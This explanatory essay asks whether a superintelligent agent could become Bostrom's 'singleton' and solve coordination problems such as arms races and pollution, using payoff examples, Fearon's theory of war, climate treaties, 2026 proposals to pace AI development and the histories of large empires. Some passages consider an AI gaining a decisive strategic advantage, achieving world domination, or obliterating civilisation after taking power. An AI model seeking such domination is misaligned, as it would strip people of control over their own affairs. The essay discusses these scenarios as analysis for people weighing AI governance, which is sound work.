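# Could a superintelligent agent solve the coordination problems that no government has solved?

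## What is a coordination problem, and what did Bostrom mean by a singleton?

A coordination problem arises when parties acting in their own interests produce an outcome they all like less than another they could reach together. Overfishing, arms races and pollution often have this form. Within a country, the usual remedy is a government, which can tax, fine and imprison. Countries have no such authority above them. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world that does have one, and he thinks a superintelligent machine could be that authority.

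### A worked case

Suppose ten states share an atmosphere. Cutting pollution takes 4 units of welfare from the state that does it and gives 1 unit to each of the ten states, including itself. A state that cuts therefore loses 3 units by doing so, however many of the others cut. So no state cuts, and none of them gains anything. If all ten had cut, each would have gained 10 units and lost 4, leaving it 6 ahead.

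| Other states that cut | Payoff from cutting | Payoff from not cutting | Payoff from not cutting, with a sure fine of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

The best result in the table, 9, goes to a state that does not cut while all the others do. This is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases in which people have to contribute something from cases in which they have to restrain themselves, such as limiting pollution. A smaller club would have the same problem. If five states all cut, each would get 5 at a cost of 4, a small gain even if the other five did nothing, but each member would still be 3 better off outside the club.

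Nobody in this example is ignorant or malicious. The ten governments could meet, agree on every number and promise to cut, and each would still gain 3 by breaking its promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because a party cannot bind itself to keep it.

In *Reflections on the Commons*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990) described the same structure on a much smaller scale, with two herders who share a meadow. If both limit their herds, each earns 10. If both graze as many animals as they like, each earns nothing. If only one holds back, that herder loses 1 and the other earns 11. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Ostrom also quotes the economist Mancur Olson, who concluded in 1965 that, except in quite small groups,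 self-interested people will not serve their common interest without "coercion or some other special device".

One such device is a fine that an authority charges every state that fails to cut. Without the fine, cutting leaves a state 3 worse off, so any fine above 3 that is sure to be imposed makes cutting the better choice. The last column of the table shows this for a fine of 4. Once every state cuts, none pays the fine and each keeps its 6.

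Certain detection is a strong assumption, though. If the authority catches cheating only half the time, a state considering cheating weighs half the fine against the 3 it would save, so the fine must exceed 6. With a chance of detection *p* and a fine *F*, the condition is *p* × *F* > 3. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the fine must exceed 30, which is three times the most a state could receive from the arrangement and might be impossible to collect.

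Wrongly fining states that did cut weakens deterrence further. Suppose the authority catches half the cheats but also fines one in five of those that did cut. Cheating then raises a state's chance of being fined by only 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5, so the fine must exceed 10 to deter it. Larger fines can make up for poor information up to a point, but no fine deters cheating if the authority fines the innocent as often as the guilty.

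The example also assumes that the ten states cannot change the rules they play under. Ostrom thought this assumption makes such models dangerous when people use them to make policy. The prisoners in the original story cannot change their situation because they are in jail, but people who share a fishery or a pasture sometimes can. Ostrom documented groups that set up their own monitoring and penalties. The arithmetic shows that something has to change the payoffs, but not that it has to be a ruler.

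### Problems that need only agreement

Many philosophers and game theorists use "coordination problem" for a milder kind of problem, in which there are several good outcomes and the parties only have to settle on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of Americans driving on the right, and David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who must match their strokes to move at all. Habit or an announcement can settle which outcome they choose, and self-interest then gives each party a reason to stick to it. A driver who expects everyone else to keep right has no wish to keep left. Such cases are not coordination problems in the sense used here, because each party's pursuit of its own interest leads to a good outcome.

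For a middle case, suppose that cuts in the pollution example achieve nothing until all ten states make them, and then bring each state 10. A state that expects the other nine to cut gains 6 by joining them and nothing by holding out, so it wants to cut. A state that doubts even one of the nine stays out, because it would lose 4 if it cut and another state didn't. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. All ten states may remain stuck at zero, so this is a coordination problem under the definition above. But reassurance that the others will cut is enough to solve it, and an inspector whom every state believes could provide that without any power to punish.

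So we can't tell from the label alone how strong a remedy has to be. An arms race, for instance, could be of either type, depending on whether a state would still want to keep its weapons if it were sure its rival would disarm. If it would, trust is not enough, and somebody has to penalize it for keeping them.

### Two wordings of one idea

In set theory, a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Bostrom borrowed the word for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He wrote the essay in 2005 and published it in a philosophy journal the following year. By his definition, the agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The opposite is a multipolar world, which has several independent powers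 and no authority above them. The ten states in the example are in a multipolar world, as are today's states.

Whether something counts as a singleton depends on what lies within its reach. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within its reach. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

The obvious examples are a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine would be another, if it were so powerful that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. But Bostrom uses "agency" very broadly, and some of his examples have no ruler in them at all. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those cultures together would count as a singleton. One can see why from the pollution case: a state that cared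 equally about all ten would see its own cut as a benefit of 10 for a price of 4, and would make it without any threat. (The values would have to be shared and not merely alike. Ten states that each care only about their own prosperity have very similar values, and the problem is untouched.)

His oddest example is a self-enforcing moral code that requires followers to treat one another better than they treat non-followers. Once enough agents have adopted it, and provided they can monitor one another, the remaining agents benefit from adopting it too. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the code requires the ten states to cut pollution, and each follower denies every non-follower trade worth half a unit. With four followers, an outsider loses 2, which is less than the 3 it saves by polluting, so it stays out. With seven followers, it loses 3.5 and joins, and each state that joins increases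 the loss for those still outside. The lost trade works like a fine that no single body imposes. But denying trade usually harms the follower who denies it as well. If it does, each follower has a reason to leave the punishing to others, so followers may free ride on enforcement. Bostrom adds that the code must prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour by world society as a whole.

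A singleton is therefore a much broader idea than a world government. According to the entry on the term at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, a singleton must behave "roughly like a coherent agent". It could still contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life.

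Some later writers use "singleton" more narrowly. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies it to a plan for putting all development of transformative AI into one global project with the authority to prevent competitors. This would end the race to build AI by leaving only one racer, whereas a fine would leave the racers in place and change their incentives. (If the ten states merged into one, the new state would face the total cost of 40 and receive the total benefit of 100, so there would be no dilemma.) But a body that controlled only AI development would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because other coordination problems, such as pollution, would remain. The paper also warns that the project might be worse than the race because of the power it would concentrate.

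Bostrom returned to the idea in the fifth chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He again defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the global level and lists examples: a democracy, a tyranny, a single dominant AI, a strong set of global norms with effective provisions for their own enforcement, or even an alien overlord. Its defining characteristic, he writes, is that it is "some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination ...".

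The 2005 essay defines a singleton by its position and powers, then adds that all singletons share "one essential property", the ability to solve global coordination problems. The book changes the emphasis by making that property the definition.

### What the definition settles, and what it leaves open

Under Bostrom's 2014 definition, a singleton is able to solve the major global coordination problems, so asking whether it could do so is redundant. A reader who grants that a superintelligent machine might become a singleton has also granted, perhaps without noticing, that it could solve these problems. The argument therefore has to be about whether such a machine could meet the definition.

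The two powers in the 2005 definition concern supremacy and control, but solving a coordination problem takes more than that. A world ruler might be impossible to overthrow and able to tax any state at will, yet unable to tell which states are polluting. This ruler could set a fine as high as it liked and still fail because, as explained above, fines that fall on the guilty and the innocent alike change nobody's choice. One could reply that such a ruler lacks "effective control" over its domain and so is not a singleton. That reply saves the definition, but only by making knowledge part of what "control" means. Under either reading, whether the power to enforce is enough remains a factual question.

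Durability raises a similar difficulty. Bostrom says that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" once formed, not that it must last forever. Read strictly, though, a regime that rivals overthrew after eighty years never had the first power, the ability to prevent any threat to its supremacy, however complete its rule looked at the time. So it is better to ask about the machine than about the singleton, namely whether a superintelligent agent could reach that position and stay there.

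A superintelligence is not necessarily a singleton. In the sense Bostrom made standard, a superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) notes that some definitions are instead based on universal intelligence and others on transformative economic capability. None of these definitions includes supremacy over other agents. In Bostrom's account, a superintelligence would also need a decisive strategic advantage to become a singleton, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Without that lead, there might be several superintelligent agents, each with its own aims and none above the others. The world would then still be multipolar, and the table of payoffs would apply to these agents as it does to states.

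*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* disputes the assumption that scaling up capability will eventually produce cooperation, as it has produced gains in reasoning and coding. The pollution case partly supports this doubt. A better reasoner in a state's position, with the same aims and no means of binding itself, would calculate the same loss of 3. Greater intelligence would help only if it changed one of those conditions, for example by making promises verifiable.

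Both of Bostrom's wordings concern what a singleton can do, not what it would do. *Singleton*, a wiki entry by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that a singleton need not support a civilisation and might obliterate it on coming to power. For a less extreme case, suppose a ruler in the ten-state example fines polluters, so that all ten states cut their pollution and each gains 6. If the ruler then taxes each state 7, the pollution has ended but every state is worse off by 1 than when there was no ruler.

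## Which coordination problems have governments left unsolved, and why?

In his 2005 essay, Bostrom lists four problems that may have no solution as long as many independent powers share the top level of the world order: arms races, a race to colonise space, extreme inequality after a technological breakthrough, and evolution towards bad outcomes. States have long experience of arms races, but the other three problems are mostly forecasts, so the case for them rests on models and analogies, some stronger than others.

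### Bostrom's four problems

An authority could stop an arms race only if it bound every state able to build the weapon, including those that have not started. A government can disarm its own citizens because it commands far more force than they do, but no government has that advantage over all the others. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 was an early attempt to create such an authority, through international control of atomic energy, but it failed when the Soviet Union would not accept it. Bostrom is mainly concerned with weapons that could cause enormous destruction or extinction, though he adds that arms races are costly even if nobody fights.

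His second problem comes from the economist Robin Hanson, whose paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models colonists who send small craft, called seeds, to "oases" such as stars, grow a colony there and then launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first. If the colonists at the front of this expansion were multiplying comfortably, some could give up a little growth to launch sooner or fly further, and they would become the new front. This continues until there is no growth left to give up. At that point, each colony at the front uses up its resources launching seeds, and on average only one of those seeds survives to found another colony. Colonists who would rather stay where they are and live well fall behind.

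An authority would have to bind every colony and its descendants, even though its orders would take years to arrive and an offender may be travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. It would probably have to settle the rules before the first ships left. Hanson's result also depends on there being enough generations for selection to act, and he grants that other assumptions would be reasonable. *Space races* describes settlers who travel very long distances in a single flight, use limited resources and pass through few generations. Selection for haste would be weaker among these settlers, and more of the commons might survive.

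The third problem arises when one state, elite group or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or to take enormous amounts of resources. To prevent this, an authority would have to bind the winner, preferably before anyone knew who it would be. Imagine two states with an equal chance of making a breakthrough worth 100. If both dislike risk, they might gladly agree that the winner will keep 60 and give the loser 40. But once one has won, the other can't collect its 40 the way a government taxes a citizen who grows rich, because the winner is a foreign power that has just become much stronger than it is.

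A side that is already sure of winning will not want such a bargain. That would be a conflict of interest, not a coordination problem in the sense used here. Bostrom acknowledges that the winner might then form a singleton itself, but he argues that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the gains more fairly.

The fourth problem can arise without anyone intending harm. Whatever leaves the most copies of itself becomes common, and Bostrom sees no firm reason to expect that this will always lead to good outcomes. A singleton could intervene by changing which traits spread. Its rules would have to cover everything that reproduces or is copied, which might include families, firms and software. A country that restrained its population alone would shrink relative to countries that did not. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, draws a similar lesson from biology, where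 genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but there is little coordination on larger scales.

Competition between firms may already work this way, on a modest scale. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, American output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, while annual hours per worker fell by only about a fifth between 1929 and 2000. According to the paper, this happened because a firm gains more by turning higher productivity into extra output than into shorter hours, whatever its competitors do. All firms therefore expand, even though they and their workers would be better off if all held back. But people may simply have preferred more goods to more leisure. The paper also cites work by Alesina and colleagues, who attribute most of the difference in hours between Europe and the United States to European labour regulation. If they are right, national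 governments can resist at least some of this pressure.

### Free riding, commitment and private information

The ten polluting states of the previous section face both free riding and a commitment problem, which makes the two easy to confuse. If the states could make binding promises, those that signed could no longer cheat, but free riding could continue because a state could still decline to sign. If the other nine signed, the tenth would still do best by staying out. The nine might threaten to abandon the treaty unless it joined, but each would lose its net gain of 5 by carrying out the threat, so the tenth has little reason to believe them.

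The two states hoping for a breakthrough have the opposite problem. Neither can gain by staying out of the deal, because it creates no shared benefit that an outsider could enjoy. Both want the deal, and it fails only because neither can commit in advance to paying the other if it wins.

Private information, which one party has and others cannot observe, is a further obstacle. Two states that could enforce an agreement might still fail to settle on terms, because each has a reason to exaggerate the least it would accept. Penalizing states that stay out of an agreement deals with free riding, and an enforcer deals with commitment, but neither reveals a state's private information.

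### Why rational states fight

Both sides in a war lose something by fighting, so both would do better to agree on the result in advance, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). An explanation of war therefore has to show what prevents that agreement. Fearon thought the common explanation, that there is no world government to stop states from fighting, left too much unexplained.

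He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can choose war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, suppose state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost A and B the fractions *a* and *b* of the stake. Both then prefer peace if A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This range is *a* + *b* wide, so some deal always beats fighting, provided that the states can divide the stake and do not enjoy gambling.

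Private information can hide that range. If each side is certain it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. Fearon argues that fully rational states with the same information would agree on the odds, so a disagreement means that at least one knows something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each gets a better bargain by appearing stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

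The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 is one of his examples. Russia refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria, largely because its leaders believed Japan would not dare attack. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved. But if Japan had announced this, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

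Commitment problems can cause war even when everyone has full information. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Expecting to meet again does not help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate later.

States could be in this position if attacking first gave a large enough advantage. Suppose, in the $100 example, that whichever side strikes first wins three times in four. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side ($75 minus the $20 cost). Each side would need more than $55 to prefer peace, but there is only $100 to share. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often eliminate every peaceful bargain, and he found no sign that European leaders reasoned this way even in July 1914. He thought it more plausible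 that such advantages narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

He thought preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before a rising one becomes too strong, was more common. In a made-up example of his argument, two states divide $100 every year for ten years. A war costs each side $20, and the winner takes the full $100 every year from that year on. Each state has an even chance of winning a war this year, but from next year the rising state would win nine times in ten.

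If the declining state fights now, it can expect $480, which is half of $1,000 less the $20 cost of war. If it waits, the rising state need only offer it what it could expect from a war next year, which is $70 (a tenth of $900, less $20). Even if the rising state also gave it all of this year's $100, its total would be only $170. An equal split every year would give each state $500, more than either can expect from war, so the shift in power causes war only because the rising state cannot commit to keeping that split once it is stronger.

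Fearon also considered whether states fight because they cannot easily divide what they are disputing, such as a throne. He found this explanation less convincing, since states can usually add payments or link one issue to another. Powell (2006) argues that such disputes are really commitment problems.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's causes, especially the commitment problem, to the period before one state develops superintelligence. If superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a state that is falling behind has the same reason to attack early as the declining state above. Bostrom's first and third problems are then hard to separate, because fear of what the winner will do makes the race more dangerous.

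Fearon leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who gain from war while their citizens suffer the harm, though he considers the second group very important in practice. Wars might still happen even if a world authority removed both of the causes he identifies.

### Why ozone was easier than carbon

Governments have sometimes solved a global problem without any authority above them. In 1987 they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which restricts the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified it, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty originally covered.

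Carbon dioxide emissions, by contrast, have risen since governments adopted the United Nations convention on climate change in 1992. Annual emissions from fossil fuels grew by more than 60 per cent, from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion tonnes in 2024.

The payoffs explain much of the difference. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that controlling CFCs under the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even acting alone, the United States, one of the largest users of CFCs, would have gained more than $1.3 trillion, whereas no state in the ten-state example gains by cutting alone.

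Other states might still have stayed out, but the protocol changed their incentives too. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, and rich members pay into a fund that covers poorer members' extra costs. It helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals and were developing substitutes. Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

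The main obstacles to cutting carbon emissions are free riding and commitment. Cuts require changing how whole economies produce energy, while most of the benefit of any one country's cuts goes to people elsewhere or in later decades. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries only. The United States never ratified it, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target. Neither country faced a penalty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, and the United States has left that agreement twice. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle, because fuel statistics give a fairly good idea of what each country emits.

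It is hard to say how much the trade ban contributed to the Montreal Protocol's success, since the substitutes arrived at about the same time. If they had been expensive, states might have been less willing to join or to enforce the ban. Cheaper solar power and batteries are now also making it more worthwhile to cut carbon, but total emissions were still rising in 2024.

### The 2026 attempts to slow AI development

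On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories and describes their concern as competitive pressure combined with accelerating progress. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reports that by the first evening, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's and DeepMind's, while SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was missing.

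The letter asks for the means to slow down in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It would bind nobody, so the US government could decline to build those means, and other governments could decline to take part.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, but they might be in a stag hunt instead, where each company would slow down if it were confident the others would too. In that case, reliable inspection would be enough, and nobody would need to impose penalties. Executives' statements can't settle which it is, because a company gains by persuading its rivals to slow down whether or not it plans to do so itself.

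Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has faced this suspicion. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said that a pause would require all the leading laboratories to join and a credible way to show that they had slowed. It offered treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and questioned whether the industry should police itself.

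On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). A company can refuse to sign, or sign and later stop complying.

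Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a US law that would require developers of the most advanced models to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept outside evaluators inside the company. The law would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The speed limit would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

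Such a law would bind companies under American jurisdiction if Congress passed it and the president signed it. Parekh reports that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. But no American law can bind the Chinese government, and Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He favours coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls on it. The law would therefore not cover China, the hardest party to bind, much as the Kyoto Protocol set no targets for most of the world.

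Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 is consistent with free riding, in which a company that holds back alone bears the whole burden. Amodei believes that restraint also brings rewards. He says that recruits choose Anthropic for particular safety practices, and that rivals become interested in those practices when they hear of it. If so, some restraint leaves a company better off overall, as cutting CFCs did for the United States. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and it concerns safety practices, which are easier to copy than a long delay.

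*The Tragedy of Productivity* ranks AI governance as a harder coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons. The ranking deserves limited weight because it comes from a heuristic index that depends on the author's own assessments. According to the paper, repeated dealings can sustain cooperation if the parties are patient and can detect and punish cheating. AI companies ordinarily deal with each other repeatedly, so a firm that cheats one year can expect retaliation the next. But if one developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage by cheating once, the threat of later retaliation would not deter it.

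Also on 30 November, Britain's Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. No guardrail limits how fast companies develop AI. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

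Any G20 member could refuse to sign the compact, or sign it and then ignore it, because the group cannot enforce its agreements. Burnham will host the Manchester summit in November 2027, although Barker (2026) suggests in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham's timeline could shift. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

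## How much control have states held, and for how long?

No state has ever controlled the whole Earth. The British Empire came closest. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Rein Taagepera, 1997) puts its area in 1920 at 35.5 million square kilometres, a little over a quarter of the world's land outside Antarctica. But several states have solved coordination problems among the people they ruled, sometimes for centuries. We can judge how much control these states had by Bostrom's two powers: supremacy over every rival and effective control of the domain.

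### Imperial China from Qin to Han

In the third century BCE, seven large states were fighting over what is now northern and central China. Each needed a big army because its neighbours had big armies. Qin ended this arms race by conquering the other six, the last of them in 221 BCE. Its king took the title of First Emperor and divided the country into commanderies (provinces that began as military outposts) and counties, run by officials who answered to him. According to UEN's *The Qin Dynasty and the Transition from Ancient to Imperial China*, his regime built more than 6,800 kilometres of road to link the capital with the provinces and the northern border. W. W. Norton's *Contact Between China and Rome* describes how officials registered commoners at sixteen, which helped the state tax them and draft them into the army and public works.

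The First Emperor also standardized the script, coins, weights, measures and the axle lengths of carts, according to a Macmillan history textbook. Standards like these need only agreement, like the rule of driving on the right. Ending the wars was harder, because each state would have gained by keeping its army while the others disbanded theirs.

The Qin dynasty fell about fourteen years after unification. The Han dynasty, which replaced it, controlled less at first. Its founder kept commanderies in the west but gave the east to relatives and leading followers, who ruled it as kings. According to TheCollector's *An Overview of the Qin and Han Chinese Dynasties*, his successors gradually broke up these kingdoms and extended the commanderies.

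Han governments kept the land tax low and sent relief after floods, droughts and famines. Such relief overcomes a commitment problem. A province with a good harvest would rather keep its grain than honour a promise to share it, but a government that taxes every province can transfer the grain anyway.

The Han emperor appointed officials down to the county and no further, so powerful local families ran much of village life. The Xiongnu, a confederation of nomads to the north, briefly held 9 million square kilometres around 180 BCE, by Taagepera's estimate. The Han empire never exceeded about 6 million. Early Han emperors gave the Xiongnu silk, grain and princesses in exchange for peace, and later ones sent huge armies against them, but the Xiongnu remained "a potent foe", in the words of Macmillan's textbook. The Han dynasty lasted about four centuries, until 220 CE, interrupted for fourteen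 years when a minister took the throne.

### The Mongol Empire

Genghis Khan united the tribes of Mongolia in 1206. His successors, the Great Khans, commanded armies across Asia, ordered censuses, collected tribute and ran a network of horse relay stations to move messages and officials. Taagepera estimates that the empire covered 24 million square kilometres at its largest, or 18 per cent of the world's land.

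One of the problems it eased was that of tolls on long trade routes. Imagine five rulers along one route. If the journey were free, 100 caravans a year would make it, and each coin added to the total toll puts off one caravan. When each ruler sets the toll that suits him best, given what the others charge, each ends up charging about 17 coins. Only about 17 caravans then travel, and each ruler collects about 280 coins a year. A single authority would do best with one toll of 50. Fifty caravans would travel, and it would collect 2,500 coins, or 500 for each of the five. The merchants would pay less as well. The five rulers fail to reach this result because each ignores the trade that his own toll costs the other four. (The invented figures leave out bandits, whom the Mongols also suppressed, and the conquests themselves, which killed millions of people.)

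Egypt, Western Europe and Japan stayed outside the Mongol Empire. Egypt's Mamluk rulers defeated a Mongol army in 1260, and two invasions of Japan failed.

On Taagepera's figures, the Mongol empire held more than half of its peak territory from about 1224 to 1310, or 86 years, but one ruler could give orders and expect the whole empire to obey for little more than fifty years. After the Great Khan Möngke died in 1259, two of his brothers fought over the succession, and by 1262 the Mongols who ruled Russia were at war with those who ruled Iran. Taagepera treats the khanate in Iran as autonomous from 1250 and the one in Russia from 1260, but counts their land as part of one empire until 1309. His figures then fall from 24 million square kilometres to 11 million in 1310. In *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026) think that this fall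 probably reflects a convention in the records and not a sudden loss of land.

Other estimates of empires' areas need the same caution. *Size and Duration of Empires* (Taagepera, 1978) dates a conquest from the first year of unbroken tribute, even if the conqueror never governed the place directly. Where vassals and overlords have competing claims, it favors the larger or more durable power. A historical map therefore shows the most territory that a state might have controlled.

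### Tokugawa Japan and its guns

Tokugawa Ieyasu became shogun, or military ruler, of Japan in 1603, after more than a century of civil war. His family held power until 1868, but the shoguns and their direct retainers controlled only about a quarter of the country's farmland. More than 250 lords governed the rest, each with his own laws, taxes and soldiers.

The Tokugawa shoguns concentrated on limiting the lords' ability to make war. From 1615 each lord could keep only one castle. From 1635 the lords had to spend alternate years in Edo, now Tokyo, and their wives and heirs had to live there permanently, in effect as hostages. During the civil wars, a lord who disarmed on his own risked losing his land to a neighbour, but under the Tokugawa it was more dangerous to arm for an attack. After the fall of Osaka castle in 1615, the lords fought no wars with one another for more than two centuries,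 although the shogunate had to put down a large peasant rebellion in 1637–38.

Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Tokugawa Japan then chose to return to the sword. If he was right, a whole society abandoned a powerful weapon that it knew how to make.

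The evidence that Japan gave up guns under the Tokugawa shogunate is weak. The shogunate did restrict gunmaking, but lords kept guns in their arsenals and went on training gunners. The historian David Howell has described how common guns were in farming villages, where peasants used them to drive off wild boar and deer. Armies stopped using guns against each other mainly because the wars had ended, which also left little incentive to improve the weapons. The peace was still an achievement, but it came after one family had already won, so it doesn't show that rivals can agree to give up a weapon while they are still competing for power.

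The peace also depended on isolation. The shogunate limited foreign trade and forbade its subjects to travel abroad, but it had no power over foreign navies. After American warships arrived in 1853, the lords began buying modern rifles. In the 1860s an alliance led by two south-western domains used these rifles to overthrow the shogunate, which had lasted 265 years.

### The Soviet Union

The Soviet government controlled more of daily life than any other government described here. The Communist Party in Moscow chose the officials of every Soviet republic, commanded the army and police, censored the press and set production targets for factories and farms. The Soviet Union covered 22.3 million square kilometres in 1945, about a sixth of the world's land.

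Moscow used this control to manage the rivers of Central Asia. Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, in the mountains, would like to release water from their dams in winter, when they need electricity for heating. Downstream, Uzbekistan, Turkmenistan and Kazakhstan need the water in summer for their crops. Moscow had the dams hold water until summer and sent the mountain republics fuel for the winter. After independence in 1991, the republics had to arrange the exchange themselves. Because the water and fuel are delivered in different seasons, whoever delivers first has to trust the other side. Fuel deliveries often fell short, and Kyrgyzstan released more of its water in winter.

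But the planners who settled this conflict also diverted so much river water to cotton that the Aral Sea, then the world's fourth-largest lake, began to dry up in the 1960s. Putting the whole river under one authority stopped the republics from competing for water, but it didn't ensure that the authority would use a sensible amount.

The Soviet government also kept peace between Armenia and Azerbaijan, which went to war over the region of Nagorno-Karabakh as the union broke up. It could not settle its own rivalry with the United States, and the two countries ran an arms race for four decades. Yugoslavia and China defied Moscow even though both were communist. The union lasted 69 years, from 1922 to 1991.

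### The League of Nations and the United Nations

Bostrom describes the League of Nations and the United Nations as the two most ambitious efforts so far to set up limited forms of world government. Neither has had the two powers in his definition, and both have depended on their members for money and soldiers.

The League of Nations, founded in 1920, settled some quarrels between smaller states. In 1921 it awarded the Åland Islands to Finland, and Sweden accepted the decision. Stronger states could simply leave. Japan did so in 1933, after the League refused to recognize its conquest of Manchuria. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, members imposed sanctions but kept selling Italy oil. Italy completed the conquest and then left too. The United States never joined. The League formally dissolved in 1946, after 26 years.

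On paper, the United Nations is stronger. Its Security Council can order sanctions that bind every member and can authorize the use of force. But the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain can each veto a decision, so the council cannot act against the states most capable of starting a world war. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine.

The United Nations has done better where no great power wanted to cheat. Its health agency led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and declared success in 1980. Every country had to keep vaccinating as long as the disease survived anywhere, so all of them gained from eradicating it. The United States and the Soviet Union both contributed during the Cold War. Much like the stag-hunt version of the pollution problem, the campaign needed money, information and confidence that other countries would do their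 part. The agency could help supply all three without any power to punish.

The United Nations has existed for 81 years, longer than the Soviet Union did. It might not have lasted so long if it had tried to coerce its strongest members.

### How long large states last

Five cases are too few to show how long central control usually lasts, but Taagepera examined 78 large polities (independent political units) that had run their full course. The median polity stayed above half of its largest stable size for 130 years, and only sixteen did so for 300 years or more. He found no tendency for this duration to rise or fall over 5,000 years. Polities that grew slowly tended to last somewhat longer, but the link was weak.

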